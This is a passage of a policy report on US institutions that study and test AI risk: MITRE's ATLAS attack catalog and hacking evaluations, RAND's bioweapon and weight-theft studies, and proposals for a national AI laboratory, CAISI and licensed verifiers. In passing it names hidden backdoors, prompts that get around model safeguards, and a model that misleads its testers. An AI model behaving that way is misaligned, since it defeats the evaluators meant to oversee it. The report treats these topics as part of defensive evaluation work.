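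The reporting project belongs to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE (2024) describes as privately funded, so at least this part of ATLAS is not FFRDC work. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to the latest round, including JPMorganChase, Siemens, Verizon and the security firm CrowdStrike.

Companies share information here without the contract clauses that gave Aerospace access to missile manufacturers' plants. They have good reasons to, because they mostly describe what outsiders did to them and learn about attacks they might face next. An AI developer has less reason to volunteer the weaknesses of its own unreleased model. Microsoft is on the list of 16, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not.

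Security teams use ATLAS to work out how someone might attack their AI systems, plan tests and identify attacks they would miss. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft told Eidson that the company had automated parts of the framework to check its critical AI systems. MITRE has also added ATLAS techniques to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks. The public evidence that ATLAS is useful comes largely from MITRE and its partners. It is clearer evidence that people use the catalog than that they suffer fewer successful attacks.

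### What ATLAS leaves out

A bank can't use ATLAS to estimate how likely an attack is. A technique graded "realized" may have worked once or a thousand times. The number of case studies grew from 33 to 57 in under a year, but this doesn't mean that attacks rose by the same proportion, because MITRE was also recruiting contributors and making it easier to submit cases. To estimate a rate, MITRE would need to know how many AI systems were in use and how many attacks their owners never noticed or never reported. Anonymity helps with the fear of embarrassment, but companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

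Checking a system against the list can also make it seem safer than it is. In a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that defenders can cover a high share of ATT&CK techniques on paper and still miss particular ways of carrying them out. ATLAS has the same format, so it probably has the same problem.

MITRE doesn't certify models as safe, and ATLAS would be a poor basis for doing so because it covers attacks on AI systems. A model can be dangerous without anyone attacking it, for example if it readily helps with a weapon or misleads the people testing it. Hackers who use AI against ordinary targets belong mainly in ATT&CK. In October, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added AI-enabled techniques to that catalog, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

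### MITRE's laboratories, tests and NIST-funded centers

MITRE also tests AI systems itself. In March 2024 it opened the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which looks for risks in AI systems that government agencies want to use. Two months later it announced the Federal AI Sandbox, an Nvidia-powered supercomputer that agencies can use to train and try out their own models. MITRE (2025) describes both as its own investments.

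Some of MITRE's tests measure how well language models can hack. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues described a set of them in *OCCULT* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released a month earlier, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the questions on a multiple-choice test of offensive hacking knowledge. Someone can know how an attack works and still fail to carry it out, so the team also built tests in simulated networks. The results are early, and newer models have long since surpassed DeepSeek-R1, but the work is closer to frontier model evaluation than anything in ATLAS.

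In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) awarded $20 million for two AI centers that MITRE would operate, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE already runs for NIST spent slightly more than that in fiscal 2024. NIST wants the new centers to develop AI agents for these fields, promote their use, evaluate the technology, and reduce the risks of insecure AI. According to NIST's announcement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will keep responsibility for the voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers.

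In their announcements, neither NIST nor MITRE said that the new centers would operate under an FFRDC contract. NIST called the arrangement an award and an agreement, and said it would draw on MITRE's long experience of running FFRDCs. MITRE said it was "building on" its role at the cybersecurity FFRDC. This wording is at least as consistent with a separate agreement as with an extension of the FFRDC contract. Unless the agreement itself says otherwise, it is not safe to assume that the centers have an FFRDC's access to data or face its ban on competing for federal contracts.

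### RAND's studies of biological risk and model theft

RAND did its best-known recent studies of AI risk in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which is separate from its four FFRDCs. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. About a dozen teams played the attackers, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans were.

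The plans made with a language model were not significantly better than those made without one. However, the study had so few teams that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from 2023. It also measured only planning, so it couldn't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reached a more worrying conclusion. Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the assumption that weapons work requires hands-on knowledge that is hard to put into words. They found that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, but they didn't test whether a novice could follow the guidance successfully. The two papers asked different questions about different models, so both can be right.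 RAND's willingness to publish both is mildly reassuring about its independence.

RAND has also studied how to protect frontier models from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. The report also sets out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. A defense FFRDC might study this kind of problem, but RAND didn't need an FFRDC to do it.

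### The dispute over RAND's donors

RAND's outside funding became controversial in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in the AI developer Anthropic. RAND had helped shape President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) recounts. The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests.

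Critics worried that a donor with strong views about catastrophic AI risk had bought influence over federal policy. RAND responded that informing policy is its job. Its reports also carry a standard statement that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. That statement offers some assurance, but a donor can still have a lot of influence by choosing which topics to fund. If a foundation pays for ten researchers to study biological risks and nobody pays for research on AI in hiring, officials who ask RAND for advice will hear much more about biological risks.

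On December 14, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, and asked how NIST would choose and oversee the research it funded. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that researchers in the field cited one another too much, rarely faced rigorous criticism, and disagreed about basic definitions. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a possible grant to RAND. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support research with the institute.

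A competition would have made it harder for NIST to favor RAND, but it wouldn't have removed the donor's influence, because philanthropic money can pay for the staff and earlier studies that make an organization the strongest bidder. But if RAND refused such money, it would study mainly what government agencies will pay for, and an agency may not want to pay for research that could embarrass it.

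The FFRDC rules couldn't settle this dispute, because they don't stop an operator from accepting a foundation grant for another division. The Air Force's renewal review of Project Air Force doesn't cover RAND's other projects. The usual conflict-of-interest test is for business interests, such as a missile manufacturer's interest in selling parts. It might cover Moskovitz's investment but not the foundation's preference for stricter AI policy, which worried the critics more.

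Formally separating RAND's divisions gives only limited protection against conflicts of interest, because they share a president, a board and a reputation. Dennis Blair's case at the Institute for Defense Analyses showed how a leader's conflict can extend to the work done under him. A government office taking RAND's advice on AI would therefore want to know who paid for the study, who paid for the time its staff spent advising, and which other grants depended on the same people.

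President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). RAND doesn't seem to have lost its place as a defense adviser because of the dispute, since the Pentagon gave it a large new task order in July 2026.

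## Proposals for an AI research and testing center, 2022 to 2026

MITRE and RAND added AI work to organizations they already ran. Others have proposed new organizations, and an early proposal discussed the FFRDC form but deferred it.

### An allied institute and Federal Frontier Labs

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended that the United States and its allies set up a joint research institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a May 2022 Stanford paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, laid out a plan for one. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay to start it, allied governments would contribute according to their means, and an American university would host and run it. Its staff would do AI research and help the member countries agree on norms for using AI.

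Zhang and colleagues thought an FFRDC would give the institute large, steady funding. But they worried that the government might not let foreign researchers see its data, that the purchasing rules would slow the start, and that people might doubt the independence of a body whose main client was always the US government. They were also concerned that FFRDCs, which agencies design for long projects, adapt badly to short ones. They preferred to begin with a cooperative agreement, a more flexible arrangement that NSF already used to give university AI institutes up to $4 million a year each. The government could consider an FFRDC once the institute was mature. A purely American testing center would face all of these problems except the one with foreign researchers.

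In March 2025, MITRE asked the White House to establish Federal Frontier Labs (MITRE, 2025). The government would fund the labs, where AI companies, universities and federal specialists would work together on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve. In a second submission that May, MITRE added that the labs could train specialized models on federal data and have computing equipment running within 12 months of authorization, but it gave no budget.

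MITRE runs six FFRDCs, so it had an interest in the outcome. It suggested that existing national laboratories and FFRDCs could start the related research program, and it cited its own Federal AI Sandbox as an example of the secure computing the proposed labs would need. MITRE describes itself as free of commercial pressure because it has no owners and sells no products, but a nonprofit can still want more work. MITRE wanted the proposed labs mainly to build and apply AI, and they would be poorly placed to judge frontier models because they would depend on the developers as partners.

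### The National AI Laboratory

The most detailed plan for a new FFRDC is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which followed the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory and choose an outside organization, probably a university or nonprofit, to run it.

The laboratory would develop tests that measure what AI models can do and predict how they will perform on real tasks. It would turn those methods into technical standards, which the Federation hopes other countries will adopt. It would look for security problems in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It would also advise the Commerce Department on which models and chips need export controls. Some staff would do long-term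 research while others would respond quickly to new models.

Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the laboratory would mostly study models that already exist. The Federation describes two sizes:

- A pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE runs for Commerce.
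- For the full laboratory, the Federation's comparison is the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

### Would it pass the tests for a new FFRDC?

The Federation of American Scientists discusses four of the FAR's conditions for a new center. The first is that existing sources can't meet the need. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute works on defense, the center MITRE runs for the Commerce Department works on cybersecurity, and the Energy Department's laboratories mostly use AI for science. Companies and universities do only some of the necessary work.

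That is more convincing for classified or confidential work than for public benchmarks. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Federation also mentions AI measurement nonprofits as possible operators, which suggests existing organizations could do part of the job under an ordinary contract. Commerce could probably satisfy this condition by narrowing the proposed mission.

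Commerce also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work, and the Federation says CAISI would provide it. CAISI's technical staff is strong enough for now, but the full laboratory would have almost nine times CAISI's current budget. The departure of a few people could also leave CAISI without the expertise it needs, and its trouble recruiting is part of why the Federation wants the laboratory.

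The other two conditions remain unresolved. The center needs reasonably steady funding, and the Federation says only that this may require continuing support from Congress. It also needs an operator free of organizational conflicts of interest. The Federation says many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, but it doesn't name a candidate or examine whether any of them have ties to AI companies.

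### Seventeen months to a contract

The ban on new defense centers does not apply to Commerce, but setting up an AI laboratory there would still take time. Commerce published its first notice for the cybersecurity FFRDC on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. If it published a notice for an AI laboratory in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would sign a contract around June 2028. The operator would then have to hire people and obtain computers.

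Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. At one release every five months, it would release three more versions between the notice for a new FFRDC and the contract to run it. A new FFRDC therefore cannot help with any model now in development. The delay matters less for research on how to measure AI, which should outlast particular models.

The Federation says the pilot could show results quickly. But a pilot FFRDC would have to go through the same steps, and the cybersecurity center, which is about the same size, took 17 months. Commerce could start sooner by giving the first projects to an existing center, if those projects fit its mission.

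### An endowed institute without models

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) draws on RAND's early history rather than the FFRDC rules. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that AI policy debates lack shared concepts as useful as deterrence and second-strike capability were for nuclear strategy. He proposes an institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, and 20 to 30 visitors a year, costing about $12 million annually.

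AI companies and foundations would provide a $250 million endowment through an irrevocable trust. Donors would have no board seats and no veto over research. The institute would have to spend 4.8 percent of the endowment each year, so its investments would need to earn that much above inflation to sustain the spending indefinitely. Wallsten would put the institute outside Washington to keep its scholars at a distance from the politicians they study.

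The institute's scholars would study competition between developers, ways to verify international agreements, and whether regulation does more harm than good, but they wouldn't test models. Wallsten compares this role to RAND's, writing that "Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND figured out how to live with it." This design avoids having to ask companies for access, but Wallsten also wants a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety policies constrain what they do, which an outsider would struggle to establish without internal records.

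Wallsten takes several objections seriously, including the possibility that AI's risks are too varied for this kind of theory. He suggests revising or abandoning the institute if its work hasn't informed any decisions after five years. He also concedes that founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the board and the rules. An endowment would stop an AI company from punishing the institute later, but the company could still favor a sympathetic first director.

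### Government examiners and national laboratories

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan in which the government would test models itself. The plan would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Federal examiners would check whether each developer followed its own safety policy and whether that policy met federal standards. The group suggests using a national laboratory's special authority over hiring and pay as one way to staff this work. It calls for dedicated funding but gives no figure.

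A companion piece, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through a year under the plan:

1. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally.
2. A team from a national laboratory gets the model without its usual safeguards, because it wants to learn what the model is capable of. Unicorn has to supply the access and computing power.
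3. The team has 30 days to run its own tests in an environment that the government controls.
4. It gets further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's testers did, and the model crosses a danger threshold in Unicorn's safety policy.
5. Unicorn stops internal use until it has added safeguards.

A separate team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently at Unicorn, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the plan. If all twelve had resident teams of that size, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners in addition to the laboratory's testers.

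Nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories are already FFRDCs, so using one would avoid creating a new center. However, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how the administration is pushing these laboratories to work with frontier developers. Los Alamos already works with OpenAI. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for its research might hesitate to give that company a damaging evaluation.

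According to the text on the website Bill Sponsor, H.R. 8516, a 2026 House bill that would write CAISI into law, uses an existing legal definition of "Federal laboratory". That definition includes FFRDCs, but it doesn't by itself give them the job of testing models.

### A larger CAISI

CAISI already does much of what a new center would do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer, a news site, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the foundation in the dispute over RAND's donors.

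Developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. The agreements may have continued, as two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. In June the administration used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but it had little influence on the matter, which White House officials and other presidential advisers largely settled.

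An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized the framework in August but didn't publish it. CAISI's duties under it therefore aren't public, though Transformer had reported that CAISI would have a "crucial" role.

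Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Wallsten notes that the institute recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So a government can assemble a good testing team without an FFRDC, although American civil service rules may make the British approach harder to copy.

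In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters wanted to authorize close to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. At that level CAISI could do slightly more of its present work, but it could not oversee a $130 million laboratory very closely.

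### Licensed private verifiers

In July, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan took a different approach with the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Commerce would license private "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to retain one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

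The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough and could see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft had CAISI's director license the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives that responsibility to a new under secretary.

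The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that paying CAISI to run the tests would not be enough, because "the tests don't exist yet." Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than lawmakers could update a fixed rule. This is a reasonable argument for letting several organizations experiment, but it also supports public research, because if verifiers invent their own tests, someone needs to check whether those tests work.

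Developers may look for lenient verifiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to disclose its funding. A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further by sending fees through a government fund, limiting how much a verifier can earn from one company, and eventually having the government assign a second verifier. It would start with government examiners because, it says, no healthy market of verifiers exists yet.

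### Can a center pay enough?

New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for most federal workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and senior researchers receive five times the limit or more. An FFRDC would be exempt from many federal pay rules, but it would still need funding for higher salaries. The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget is about $186,000 for each of its 700 employees, including the cost of buildings and computers. If the AI laboratory had the same budget and hired 100 researchers at $600,000 each, their pay would take up nearly half of it. The laboratory could hire a small number of highly paid researchers or several hundred people at ordinary pay, but $130 million wouldn't cover both.

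The Federation replies that some researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results, and that top industry researchers have been seeking university jobs even though they pay much less. Wallsten also relies on the appeal of that freedom. He budgets $200,000 to $300,000 for each senior scholar, including benefits, and lets visitors keep their existing jobs. The talent at CAISI suggests that a small team can recruit this way. The appeal would be weaker at a laboratory whose sponsor could stop it from publishing.

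### Does special access include the models?

An FFRDC's special access to suppliers' data doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a model. Commerce could try to require access in federal contracts for AI services, as the Air Force did for Aerospace, but a developer might refuse to sell on those terms. A purchase might also cover only the finished product, leaving out earlier versions and models the company uses internally.

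The Federation points out that much published research on evaluation uses models that are already available. Access to such models is enough for developing methods and for examining foreign models whose weights anyone can download. But to find a dangerous ability before a company starts using a model, the laboratory would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access. Americans for Responsible Innovation would ask Congress for such a law. The FRONTIER Act provides verifiers with a company's materials, records and assessments, which may or may not include the chance to test a model themselves.

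An FFRDC might still get consent more easily than a commercial testing firm, because it is barred from competing for other federal contracts.

### Who could run it?

Most of the obvious candidates to operate the center have some connection to AI developers. Microsoft helped create MITRE's ATLAS, and RAND took money from a foundation whose main funder had invested in Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Intel contributed to NSF's university AI institutes, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 2025, Scale, CAISI's partner on the chemistry benchmark, sold a 49 percent stake to Meta, which develops its own models.

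Some of these ties matter more than others. A company that helps pay for a public catalog of attacks gains little control over tests of its models, whereas a part-owner has a direct financial interest. Commerce could found a new nonprofit, as in the Aerospace example, but many of the best candidates for its staff would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. The Federation recognizes that owning shares makes it harder for researchers to join the government. Shares would cause a similar problem at an FFRDC, so the operator would need firm rules on staff selling them and staying out of tests of former employers.

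### What if the sponsor dislikes the findings?

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November it had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

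Wallsten had already used the office's 2025 change of name and mission to argue for an institute outside government. The original AI Safety Institute's testing work continued, so his claim that the administration "dismantled" the institute goes too far. But CAISI did lose the freedom to publish and much of its influence.

An FFRDC would have somewhat more protection. Its employees would work for the operator, so the White House couldn't simply replace its director. But Commerce would assign its projects, pay for them and review the arrangement at least every five years. The Federation wants the laboratory to work closely with CAISI and align its mission with Commerce's. It promises that researchers could publish, but doesn't explain how the laboratory would ensure this if Commerce objected.

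The other plans would make findings harder to suppress. Wallsten's institute wouldn't need the government's money or permission. The Americans for Responsible Innovation plan would write the examiners' duties into law, although most of the examiners' findings would stay confidential. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish redacted reports of yearly audits that check whether they follow their own safety policies. Those reports would also go to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who asked for them, so Commerce couldn't suppress them on its own.
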